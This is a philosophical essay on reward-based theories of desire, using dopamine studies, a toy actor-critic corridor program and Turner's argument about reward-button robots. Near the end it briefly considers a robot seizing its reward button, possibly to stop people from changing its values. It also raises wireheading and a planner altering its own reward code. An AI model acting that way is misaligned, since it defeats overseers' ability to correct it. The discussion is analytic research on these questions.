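In the learning rule, the reward a learner receives and the reward it expects are separate quantities. Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to reward received. On their view, wanting a drug means that the drug, once taken, counts as a reward. According to Pober, they interpret Berridge and Robinson's findings as showing that drugs affect expected reward, so that the addict's reward system keeps predicting more reward than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder accept that addicts desire the drug for its own sake, but they do not count the extra motivation from the faulty prediction as part of that desire.

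Each disappointing dose should lower the prediction, yet it stays too high. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) mentions a proposal that drugs produce prediction errors without limit. A drug can raise dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the drug. Suppose this keeps what the brain treats as the error at 0.2 or more, whatever the user expects. With a learning rate of one half, the value of the drug's cues then rises by at least 0.1 with every dose. The value of the mouse's sound, by contrast, stopped rising near 1 because the cheese no longer surprised the mouse.

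Whether desire lies in reward received or reward expected matters for blame, because Arpaly and Schroeder judge people by the desires they act on. Suppose two people steal from a friend to buy cocaine and are equally strongly moved to do it. One is an addict, while the other simply wants cocaine that much. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, the addict is less to blame because part of what moved him was a bad prediction and not a desire. If Pober is right that desire consists in the expectation of reward, the addict's desire is as strong as the other thief's, and this excuse fails. Pober allows that there may be other reasons to blame addicts less.

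### Marge and Homer

Pober introduces his revised theory with two cases. Marge has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the idea, but tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them and orders them from then on. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

If desire depends on what turns out to be rewarding, then Marge wanted frog legs all along, and Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Pober thinks both conclusions are wrong. It seems more natural to say that Marge came to want frog legs at the party and that Homer wanted the Milky Way until he tasted it.

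Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Marge and Homer had slightly different desires. Perhaps Marge wanted food that tastes like chicken and did not know that frog legs do. Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober accepts that this answer is coherent, and he does not rely on the cases to support his theory. Homer's case is the weaker one, since people disappointed in this way sometimes say that what they got wasn't what they wanted.

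On the revised theory, to desire something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding. This expectation sits at a lower level than belief. Marge believed that she would hate frog legs, whereas Homer's watering mouth was a sign of the lower-level expectation, which he might have had whatever he believed. Pober identifies the standing desire for juice with a readiness to produce a learning signal in response to cues for juice, such as the light in Schultz's experiments. Most things we enjoy have such cues, since even the look of a food comes to predict its taste. The exceptions are things we have no idea we will like. The theory therefore seems to imply that a newborn does not want its first milk, unless it is born with a response to some cue for milk.

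### Whether expectation is the only possible cause

Pober's main argument is that received reward comes too late to be what desire consists in. Desires cause people to try to get things, but the part of the system that registers received reward becomes active only once they have got them. The part that registers expected reward can become active as soon as a cue appears, so an occurrent desire, the kind that moves someone to act now, must be activity in the expectation part. Pober compares a standing desire to a light bulb and an occurrent desire to the same bulb switched on, and concludes that standing desires must belong to the expectation part as well.

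The argument depends heavily on the comparison with the bulb, which Arpaly and Schroeder need not accept. They could say that a desire for juice causes action indirectly. On this account, the monkey reaches for the lever because the light makes it expect juice, and it expects juice because juice has been a reward in the past. But if the monkey's taste changed overnight, so that juice was no longer a reward, it would still reach for the lever the next morning. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that it no longer wanted juice. Pober can say that it wanted juice and was about to be disappointed, which seems the better description.

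Arpaly and Schroeder considered placing desire in the expectation of reward and rejected the idea. In a passage that Pober quotes, they write that predictions "are true or false", whereas desires are neither. Philosophers often describe this as a difference in *direction of fit*, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to be changed to match a desire.

Pober replies with a distinction from the philosopher Bence Nanay between what a mental state represents and what its owner should do with it. Suppose someone believes that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also wants it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, which is true if the sun shines, but they have different uses. If the morning is grey, she should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, the desire would be a reason to switch it on. Pober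 concludes that a desire can have the content of a prediction as long as we do not treat it as we treat a predictive belief.

However, the reward system revises its expectations rather as people revise their beliefs. When the bar is less rewarding than expected, Homer's reward system lowers its expectation, much as the forecaster corrects her forecast. Pober could answer that the same expectation also moved Homer to unwrap the bar, as a desire would, and that many desires fade after a disappointment. This seems right, but it makes desires more like estimates of value that can be mistaken. That is close to de Font-Reaulx's view and further from the traditional contrast between desire and belief.

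### What dopamine signals

Both versions of the theory rely on the idea that dopamine signals a prediction error. Dopamine signals can closely resemble such errors, a finding that Dudhabhate and Costa describe as probably one of the most replicated in neuroscience. There is also causal evidence from a blocking experiment in rats. Blocking normally prevents animals from learning about an added cue, but the rats did learn about it when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated their dopamine neurons. However, some dopamine neurons do not seem to signal reward prediction errors, especially those that project to brain regions other than the nucleus accumbens.

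Evidence for incentive salience comes from differences between animals. When a lever signals that food is about to drop into a tray, some rats approach the lever and others go to the tray, though both groups have learned that the lever predicts food. According to the review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, the dopamine response moves from the food to the signal only in the animals that approach the signal. Blocking dopamine receptors prevents animals from learning to approach the signal but not from learning to go to the food. If dopamine were simply a prediction error used for learning, both groups should show the same dopamine response and the same effect of blocking it.

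*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) makes these two interpretations easier to combine. It analyses recordings from mice that licked a spout in anticipation of water after a smell. Even when the mice had fully learned the task, they licked more on trials where the smell produced a larger burst of dopamine. In at least some phases of the experiment, spontaneous bursts between trials also came just before an increase in licking. In the model that fits these results best, dopamine carries a prediction error that both affects behaviour immediately and changes later behaviour through learning.

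Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose a more radical alternative. The prediction-error model has animals learn how often a cue leads to reward. On their account, an animal that receives a reward looks back and learns how often the cue came before it, compared with chance. Dopamine signals whether an event is worth finding the cause of. The two frequencies can be very different. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and sugar follows it on 10 occasions, and the animal gets no other sugar. The tone preceded every reward, although it leads to reward only 10% of the time. The animal can work out the second figure from the first by Bayes' rule:

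P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1

Jeong and colleagues compared the two accounts in eleven tests on mice. In the first, mice that had never tasted sugar solution received drops of it at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, the experimenters stopped giving sugar after a tone that had previously signalled it. The mice stopped licking, but the tone still produced a dopamine response long afterwards.

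Later results are mixed. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) describes mice that received extra rewards between the usual trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, licking and dopamine responses to the original cue fell. When another cue announced them, neither changed. This conflicts with the causal-learning account, which predicts a fall in both cases because the original cue precedes a smaller share of the rewards. The prediction-error model can explain the difference, because its error is the rise in expected value when the cue appears. If unannounced rewards give the waiting period a value of 0.4, for example, a cue worth 1 produces an error of only 0.6. If the extra rewards have their own cue, the value of waiting stays low and the error stays large.

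Two studies from 2026 favour the causal-learning account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave some mice a tone and sugar about once a minute and others about once every ten minutes. The first group needed an average of 94 trials to learn the connection and the second 8.8, so both took about the same total time. The usual prediction-error models do not predict this, because they treat the learning rate as a free parameter.

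In the other study, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that either of two tones might be followed by sugar. They then played the first tone without sugar until the mice stopped responding to it. Mice that still got sugar after the second tone during this period were much slower to relearn the first one later, and 40% of them never did. It was as if the rewards that came without the first tone had erased the memory of it. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine at those rewards, the memory remained. This might help explain why people who abstain from a drug are prone to relapse, since abstinence provides no rewards without the drug cue. However, all three studies that support the account come from the same laboratory in San Francisco, and the conflicting result with announced rewards still needs an explanation.

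### If dopamine is not a prediction error

Pober leaves open which parts of the brain do the calculations his theory needs. To his knowledge, nobody has challenged the idea that the brain processes and predicts reward. The causal-learning account is consistent with that idea, since it holds that mice still predict rewards but derive the predictions from what they have learned about causes. If that account is right, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory would need only a small change. Some events, such as a taste of sugar, would still trigger learning from the start, and to desire sugar would be to treat it as something whose causes are worth learning.

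The revised theory would need more changes. Pober describes a desire both as an expectation of reward and as a readiness to produce a learning signal in response to cues. On the causal-learning account, an animal can have one without the other. The mice that had stopped getting sugar after the tone no longer seemed to expect it, but the tone still triggered dopamine. Pober would have to choose between the two descriptions, and his timing argument suggests he should keep the expectation, since that is what moves the mouse to lick.

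Both theories also need to say which learning signals count as reward signals. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no reward value for the animals. A rat presumably does not desire such a cue just because it was surprising. So reward theorists cannot identify reward with whatever contributes to a dopamine error signal.

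The damage to the reward theory is greater if dopamine produces wanting and plays no part in learning. Schroeder's case that reward signals cause both action and pleasure depends on the learning signal being the same thing as the dopamine that helps to start movements. Liking also seems to have separate causes. *The debate over dopamine's role in reward* (Berridge 2006) describes tiny areas of the rat forebrain where opioids, not dopamine, increase liking for sweet tastes. The word "desire" might then name several different things, much as "jade" names more than one mineral. Pober's timing argument would still show that whatever moves us is active before the reward arrives, and the objection about truth and falsity would no longer apply, since incentive salience is not a prediction. But a theory that identified desire with incentive salience would no longer define desire by learning, and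 would be much closer to the action theory.

The dispute about blame would also change. Pober acknowledges that Berridge and Robinson do not think the relevant brain structures compute expected and received reward, so the addict's "faulty prediction" is a philosopher's interpretation of their findings. On Berridge and Robinson's own account, the urge can stay strong even when the addict no longer expects to like the drug much. Arpaly and Schroeder could still partly excuse the addict if this urge is not an intrinsic desire. That depends on whether someone can desire a thing for its own sake while getting little pleasure from it and sincerely wanting to be rid of the urge.

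## A small learning program put to the test of the reward theories

Theories of desire are simpler to test on a short computer program than on an animal's brain, which does many things at once and whose dopamine signals neuroscientists interpret differently. Anyone can read the program's reward, expectations and policy, and can delete one of them to see what changes. The program here is an *actor-critic* learner, which combines a policy (the actor) with a learned value function (the critic).

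### Three passes through a corridor

The corridor has three places in a row: a light, a lever and a cup of juice. At each place the program either goes on or leaves. Going on from the lever means pressing it, and going on from the juice means drinking it. Drinking gives a reward of 1 and ends the pass. Leaving ends the pass without a reward. The program's only input is the number of the place it is in (1, 2 or 3).

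The critic stores a value V for each place. The actor stores a parameter θ for each place and goes on with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). All six numbers start at 0, so at first the program goes on half the time. Whenever it goes on, it makes three calculations:

error = r + V(next place) − V(this place)

V(this place) ← V(this place) + 0.5 × error

θ(this place) ← θ(this place) + error × (1 − p)

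The last line is a policy-gradient update with a step size of 1, in which 1 − p is the gradient of the log probability of going on. It uses the prediction error, calculated without discounting, where REINFORCE uses the return, so the actor learns at every step instead of waiting for the end of the pass. When the program leaves instead of going on, it does the same calculations but sets the reward and the value of the next place to 0 and replaces 1 − p with −p. Leaving a place that has gained value therefore produces a negative error, which makes leaving less likely in future.

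An untrained program drinks the juice on one pass in eight. Until it does so, nothing changes, because it neither receives nor expects any reward. Suppose it then drinks the juice on three passes in a row:

| | V(light) | V(lever) | V(juice) | p at light | p at lever | p at juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 62% |
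| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| After pass 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 53% | 62% | 68% |

On the first pass only the last step produces an error. On the second, pressing the lever brings no reward, but it leads to a place that now has a value of 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and the lever gains value. On the third pass the same thing happens one step earlier, and the light gains value although no reward has ever come there. After many more passes all three values are close to 1 and the program almost always goes on.

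The actor never uses the critic's values when it picks an action. The critic affects behaviour only through the error, which changes the actor's parameters for later choices.

### What each theory finds in the program

The trained program reliably gets juice to drink, so on the crude action theory it desires juice. Stalnaker's version also depends on what the program would do if its beliefs were true, which is hard to assess because the program stores nothing about where its actions lead. If an experimenter disabled the lever and hung a rope beside it that gave access to the juice, the program would keep pressing the lever. Pineda-Oliva's version doesn't require beliefs, but we would still expect a program that desires juice to have some flexibility about means, and this one has only three separate tendencies.

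The original reward theory has a different problem. Schroeder's full definition, which Haas quotes in *Reinforcement Learning*, is that to desire something is to use one's capacity to represent it to constitute it as a reward. In the corridor, juice is a reward because a line of code gives a reward of 1 for drinking at the third place. An engineer wrote that line as part of the simulated corridor, and it checks the corridor's own record of where the program is. Suppose a fault gives the program an input of 1 when it is really at the juice. The program then has no sign of juice, but if it goes on, the code still gives the reward. The monkeys' dopamine neurons, in contrast, responded to juice only through the monkeys' own senses. Juice certainly changes the program, but it is unclear whether the program itself constitutes juice as a reward.

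In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan argues that an actor-critic program does meet the definition. Tan's example learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. To show that it has representations, Tan uses a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On this theory, an internal state has content if the system uses the state's correlation with something to produce a result reliably, and a process such as learning from feedback has made that result stable. The trained program keeps the pole up whichever way it tips, and it learned to do this from feedback, using an error signal that tracks the gap between actual and expected reward.

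Tan then argues that the program treats the number r as a reward because the error is r minus the expectation. With the subtraction reversed, the program would learn to choose actions that turned out worse than expected.

This argument shows that the program treats a number as a reward, while the theory is about the thing represented. The number may represent juice, since it is 1 only when the program drinks. But the engineer could have assigned 1 to standing still, and the number itself would have been the same. If the program desires the number, Tan has reached the answer that Schroeder's theory was supposed to avoid in the monkey's case.

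### Where the program ends

A defender of the original theory could count the reward code as part of the program. Computer scientists already draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places. According to the survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), an external critic supplies the reward in the traditional set-up, but Singh and colleagues treat all reward as coming from an environment inside the agent. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes learners of this second type, in which a reward model in the same "organism" as the agent converts outside stimuli, such as a parent's praise, into reward signals.

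For many algorithms, the choice of where to draw the boundary between agent and environment makes no difference to behaviour. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) calls the boundary "only a subjective choice" in such cases, provided the method for approximating values stays the same. The original theory would then make a program's desires depend on where someone chose to draw the boundary. An animal has a skin and a body that evolved as a unit, but nothing comparable settles where a program ends, and the theory of reinforcement learning doesn't settle it either. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, report a recent complaint that the field describes the environment in great detail but has no formal theory of the agent.

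The issue is not only about words, however. Suppose the engineer rewrites the reward function so that it checks the program's own input and gives a reward of 1 whenever that input is 3 and the program goes on. In the normal corridor, nothing changes. With the faulty input, the old program would still be rewarded for drinking juice that its input did not indicate, while the new one would not. The new program's representation of juice does contribute to its learning signal, as the original theory requires. The theory can therefore give a definite answer, but an odd one, since it implies that an engineer could give a program a desire by editing one line, without changing anything the program does in ordinary conditions.

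Pober's revised theory avoids this difficulty because the critic is plainly part of the program. After training, V(juice) is close to 1, which looks like an expectation that juice will be rewarding. Arriving at the light also produces a learning signal if the program, like the monkeys between trials, expected nothing before the pass began. The program therefore seems to meet both parts of Pober's definition.

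But the critic's table doesn't show what the program wants. The light, the lever and the juice all have values close to 1, and nothing in the table marks juice as the end and the other two as means. Pober requires an association within the learner between a cue and the thing it predicts. The light has its value because juice followed it, but the program records only the number. Haas defends a *valuational theory*, on which an organism desires whatever it unconsciously attributes reward or expected value to. This theory has the advantage of covering instrumental desires, and on it the program could desire the lever as well as the juice. But to tell which desire is instrumental, we would again have to look at the reward function, outside the learner.

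The program is also a problem for Pober's argument that only the expectation of reward is active early enough to move an animal to act. In the corridor, the actor chooses the action, and the critic's expectation plays no part in the choice when it is made. The argument fits designs like the one Tan describes better, because there the critic's estimates are inputs to the actor, so a higher expected reward directly makes an action more likely. Whether the program has a desire that moves it to act, according to the revised theory, thus depends on whether the critic's estimates feed into the actor, which one could not discover by watching the program move down the corridor.

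### Freezing the learner

Engineers often stop a program's learning once it performs well enough. With the corridor program, they could set both step sizes to zero, which would keep the actor and the critic but stop them from changing. They could also delete the critic and the reward function and keep only the actor's three parameters. Either way, the program would walk to the juice exactly as before.

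| | Still learning | Step sizes at zero | Actor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude action theory | desires juice | desires juice | desires juice |
| Original reward theory | unclear | doubtful | no desire |
| Revised reward theory | desires something | desires something, if expectation is enough | no desire |

With the step sizes at zero, the program can still calculate an error, but the error changes nothing. Tan holds that what matters is producing a learning signal, and that the learning itself "may or may not happen". This seems right for people. If a drug stopped someone's brain from changing for an hour, we would still say she wanted coffee if she went looking for it, enjoyed it when she found some, and was annoyed when the pot was empty.

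The program is a harder case. If Schroeder is right about the brain, the woman's reward signals would still help to start her movements and cause her pleasure while the drug blocked their effect on learning. The program's error signal has no function except to drive learning, so with the step sizes at zero it is no longer a learning signal. Pober can more easily say that the desire survives, since the critic's expectations remain, but he would again have to treat the expectation alone as enough for desire.

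When only the actor is left, both reward theories imply that the desire has gone, although the behaviour is the same. That is believable for this program. The remaining behaviour resembles a habit, like that of Tan's character Phong, who leaves the refrigerator door open when he is hungry and is annoyed to find the milk spoiled. If drinking the juice began to bring a reward of −1, a learning program would gradually stop drinking it, but the frozen actor would continue indefinitely.

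The answer is harder to accept as a general rule, because it implies that deleting a component can remove all of a program's desires even if that component had no effect on the program's present behaviour. The crude action theory avoids this implication, but only by treating the frozen actor exactly like Radioman.

### Agents with a history

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, approaches frozen programs by asking how they came to act as they do. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of agency, on which behaviour is action if thought governs it. This requires an internal state that correlates with some feature of the environment, and the system must learn to produce a certain behaviour in that state partly because of the correlation. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system is in the state that correlates with red pellets. The state then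 causes the pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske says that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

The learning requirement excludes thermostats. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but only because someone built it that way. The requirement also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

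Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are still too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, was trained by *supervised learning*. It assigned each training image to one of 1,000 categories, and the training procedure then supplied the correct label and adjusted the network towards it. Patterns of activity in the network came to correlate with pandas, and they caused the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

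Reinforcement learning differs in two ways that matter to Butlin. The feedback does not show which output would have been correct, and each output affects what the learner encounters next. Nobody labels going on from the light as correct, and it brings no immediate reward. The program learns to do it because it leads to the lever and so to the juice. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*. On his view, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively as a result of a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must function to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

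The corridor program qualifies as an agent, and so does DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. A program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best generally does not, because its choices do not change its situation. Butlin also denies that language models are agents if they have only learned to predict the next word, because their outputs during that training do not affect their later inputs.

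Under Butlin's criterion, a frozen program remains an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of past learning. An engineer could train a second program by supervised learning to copy the first, with "go on" as the correct label at each place. The copy might end up with the same three parameters, but on Butlin's view it would not be an agent. He likewise accepts that Swampman, a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent when he first appeared, because he had not learned anything.

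Butlin argues that two identical programs can differ in this way, even though they will do the same things in every situation, because a system's history can set a standard for its success. Biologists commonly say that the heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping blood, so a heart that has never pumped is still malfunctioning. In Butlin's view, learning can set standards too, and learning that is sensitive to instrumental value gives a goal to the whole system, whereas ordinary selection gives functions to its parts. The frozen program has therefore done badly if it leaves before the juice. If the copy leaves, it has also failed by the standard of its training, but only because it gave the wrong output for that place.

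This is a reasonable account of why we evaluate the two programs differently, but it is less helpful for understanding desire. Butlin says it is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way instead of from habit. The goal he attributes to reinforcement learners also seems to be reward itself, since he explains their actions by their contribution to greater reward. But a system need not represent the standard by which we judge it, so the frozen program can have reward as its goal in this sense without wanting anything.

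### Programs that look ahead

Some reinforcement learners store a model of their environment and use it to plan. Butlin (2023) gives the example of R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of which state each action leads to and another of the reward to expect in each state. To choose an action, it works through every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action of the best one. Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that programs that search ahead with a model in this way are capable of something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

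The corridor example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a planning program has learned that both the lever and a rope lead to the juice, and has always used the lever because it is quicker. When it learns that the lever is broken, it can work out that it should pull the rope without first failing at the lever repeatedly. The program has and uses the information that the rope leads to the juice, so this information can serve as its reason for pulling the rope.

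A planning program also solves several of the problems that the actor-critic program raised. It acts in ways that would bring about juice if its model were true, as Stalnaker's theory requires. Its reward table has a 1 for juice and 0 for the light and the lever, so the distinction between end and means is now inside the program. And if engineers freeze the tables, the program can still choose new means within what it knows, and it uses its expectations whenever it acts. The frozen planner has a much better claim to want juice than the frozen actor does. Because it acts on what its table lists as rewarding, its claim rests on planning more than on learning, which favours the action theory. (A planner whose model covered its own reward code might also see a use for changing that code.)

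Butlin requires learning as well as planning, because if a programmer supplies the whole model, the program has little independence from what the programmer knew. A defender of the action theory need not agree, since a creature born knowing where to find food could surely still want to eat.

### Desires for trivial programs

The actor-critic program stores six numbers, and a student could write it in an afternoon. Many people will see a theory's implication that this program wants juice as a reason to reject the theory. The objection applies most directly to the crude action theory and the revised reward theory, but it would also apply to the original theory after a small change to the reward code.

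One reply is to accept the result. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) goes further and argues that present reinforcement learners deserve a very small but nonzero degree of moral consideration. He reasons that sentience comes in degrees, depending on the number and complexity of the relevant mental operations a system performs. Reinforcement learning programs perform simplified versions of some operations that matter for an animal's wellbeing, so they have a little of what gives animals moral importance. To support the claim that sentience comes in degrees, he appeals to evolution. If sentience had appeared all at once, two wholly unconscious parents would at some point have had a child who grew up to be fully conscious.

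This reply partly answers the objection. Saying that the corridor program has a desire sounds absurd partly because it suggests that we should care whether the program gets its juice. If the program's moral weight is close to zero, or if desire without feeling has no moral weight, then saying so has no alarming consequences. But the argument from evolution shows only that there is no sharp line. A quantity can grow gradually from zero, and the corridor program may be at zero.

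Another reply is to add conditions on desire. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. Requiring this ability for desire would exclude the actor-critic program but not the planner. But a planner for the corridor is trivial too. For each of two actions in each of three places, it needs to store where the action leads and how much reward it brings, which makes twelve entries.

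Tomasik explains that this keeps happening because, for any simple criterion for a mental property, a programmer can build a trivial example that meets it. He compares this to Campbell's law, that people corrupt a measure once they use it to make decisions. In one of his examples, a robot roughly satisfies a leading theory of consciousness by comparing its readings of light, temperature and energy with their usual levels and broadcasting the most unusual one to the rest of its program. He proposes using many criteria together. For desire, these might include finding new means, representing the thing wanted, and giving it up when it stops being rewarding. A program that did all this across many kinds of situation would no longer be trivial, and saying that it wanted something would no longer seem absurd. Butlin has since proposed his own conditions for desire in agents built on language models.

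The last reply is to restrict the theory to brains, which the natural-kind method seems to allow. If desire is what the dopamine system does in animals, a program that imitates it might be like the liquid in Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, which looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition and so is not water. Tan rejects the restriction because it would deny desires to any creature with a different nervous system, however much it behaved like us. The restriction is also hard to square with Pober's position. He describes the reward system as a functional kind, defined by its inputs, outputs and calculations, that happens to consist of dopamine circuits in mammals. On that view, it is hard to see why the calculations have to take place in a brain.

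The method does support a narrower restriction. The method is to look for whatever causes the familiar effects of desire, and the corridor program shows almost none of those effects. It has no feelings or thoughts that a desire could influence, and its actions come from three parameters. Sharing an equation with the brain is therefore weak evidence that the program has desires, just as sharing one chemical property with water would be weak evidence that a liquid is water. A larger program that also planned, changed its aims and directed its attention would show more effects whose cause the method could look for, whatever the program was made of.

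## The robot and the reward button

In the corridor, the program could neither perceive nor change the line of code that produced its reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner considers a robot that could do both. A person trains it by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and each press sends a reward to the algorithm that updates the robot's neural network. Eventually the robot understands what the button does. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that, contrary to what many people expect, the robot probably would not then seize the button and press it over and over, or at least not for the sake of the reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the robot might still seize the button to stop people from changing its values.

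Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so a reward optimizer need not represent reward at all. The rats that pressed a bar for brain stimulation, often in preference to food, nearly fit the definition, but the reward theory doesn't imply that they want the signal. In 2023 Turner added that his essay is about policy-gradient methods. These include REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used later method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

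### What the button presses strengthen

Turner begins with a person eating pizza with friends. The first bite triggers a reward signal, and her brain then strengthens whatever led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or the habit of taking out her wallet at the till. Working out which thoughts and actions were responsible is called *credit assignment*. If she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the signal would strengthen that thought too, and she would become more likely to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that people can become reward optimizers in this way. But reward does not automatically produce thoughts about reward, and someone buying pizza may be thinking only about pizza.

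While the robot learns to clear up, its network is presumably processing information about trash, cans and its own gripper, so the button presses strengthen links like the one between seeing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that pressing the button would update its network to make it press the button more, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", a term that doesn't suggest something desirable.

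*Self-dialogue*, an imagined debate between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, includes an example that supports the opposite intuition. A machine gives you a delicious cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. You want the cookies, not the clouds, and you would break into the machine and take them if you could. By analogy, the robot would want the presses, not the clean room. But the example assumes that you already like cookies. You can also see and taste a cookie, as the monkey can its juice, whereas the robot's policy need not receive the reward signal at all. The signal is more like the cookie's effect on your brain's learning system, which most people who eat cookies have never thought about.

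One might reply that the robot could have had the thought "putting trash away will lead to reward" early in training, in which case the button presses would have strengthened it. Turner answers that if the room has blue walls, the robot could equally have thought "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". He asks why we should expect either thought.

This part of the argument is weaker than it first appeared. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but changed the wording in November 2022 because this is not true of policy-gradient methods in general. The update moves the parameters in whatever direction makes the rewarded action more likely, and over time this can build a computation that hardly existed before. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gives GPT-3, an early large language model, as an example.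 It learned to use the meanings of words even though its parameters were random when training began, so it had no thoughts about those meanings to strengthen.

Turner replies that training builds the distinctions a network needs for choosing actions. A network learning to leave a maze has to tell exits from walls, or it will run into walls. It doesn't need to represent the computer memory that stores its reward. His argument is plausible when detecting trash is enough to pick the right action, but it is less clear when success depends on what the person with the button notices.

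### An action the robot never tries

The robot might also press the button by accident and so discover that it pays. Suppose it has two actions, clearing trash for a reward of 1 and pressing the button for a reward of 10. As with the mouse's two feeders, a single parameter θ sets the probability of clearing trash at p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the step size is 0.2. The REINFORCE updates are:

after clearing trash: θ ← θ + 0.2 × 1 × (1 − p)

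after pressing the button: θ ← θ − 0.2 × 10 × p

Suppose the robot starts with a 10% chance of pressing the button. If it clears trash, θ rises by 0.02 and that chance falls to 9.8%. If it presses the button instead, θ falls by 1.8 and the chance rises to 40%. A second press raises it to 69%.

To find the average change in θ, multiply each update by the probability of the action that produces it and add the results:

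average change = 0.2 × p(1 − p) × (1 − 10)

The last bracket is negative, so on average training pushes the robot towards the button. But the push also depends on how often the robot already presses it:

| Chance of pressing the button | Average change in θ per trial |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.162 |
| 1% | −0.018 |
| one in a million | −0.0000018 |
| zero | 0 |

In the last row, the change would still be zero if the button gave a reward of a billion. A policy of this form never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so a robot that trained forever would eventually press the button. But if the chance of a press is one in a million per trial, the robot has only about a 1% chance of pressing it in 10,000 trials, and each success with trash lowers the chance further. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can understand what pressing it would do, just as parents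 should keep cocaine away from a baby.

In a real network, the two actions would share many parameters, so training one could change the other. A robot that had learned to press lift buttons might press this one too. Even then, the size of the button's reward would make no difference until after the first press.

A real robot would not meet the conditions of one of the theorems that seem to guarantee it will seek the most reward. The theorem concerns *value iteration*, a method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the rewards and values of the states it leads to. Under the theorem's conditions, which include covering every state and action, the method is certain to find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner imagines that cocaine on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. Its value would spread back through the table of values, one state at a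 time, until the learner set off to get it. But a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so its designers would not let it explore that way.

A capable robot might also avoid the button on purpose, using the same foresight that lets it avoid damaging itself. Turner argues that if the robot already cares about clearing trash, it will foresee that pressing the button would make it care about button presses instead, leaving trash on the floor. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes compares this to his own decision to stay away from highly addictive drugs.

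However, a robot that wants to protect its values can also have a reason to collect reward. Byrnes notes that this depends on how the updates work. If each reward strengthens the behaviour just before it, the robot protects its values by avoiding rewards for other things. If training instead keeps or discards whole policies according to their total score, as evolution does with organisms, a robot that cares about trash should collect every reward it can, so that its policy survives.

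### Selection for reward and for what comes with it

Many people expect training to produce policies that pursue reward because it selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genes that spread but did not produce people who care mainly about spreading their genes. The inference from "selected for X" to "pursues X" is therefore invalid in general, even if its conclusion is sometimes true.

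He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always comes with it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then a robot that pursues reward will score the same as one that pursues the goal or one that pursues red objects. Training therefore can't favour the reward-pursuing robot on the basis of score.

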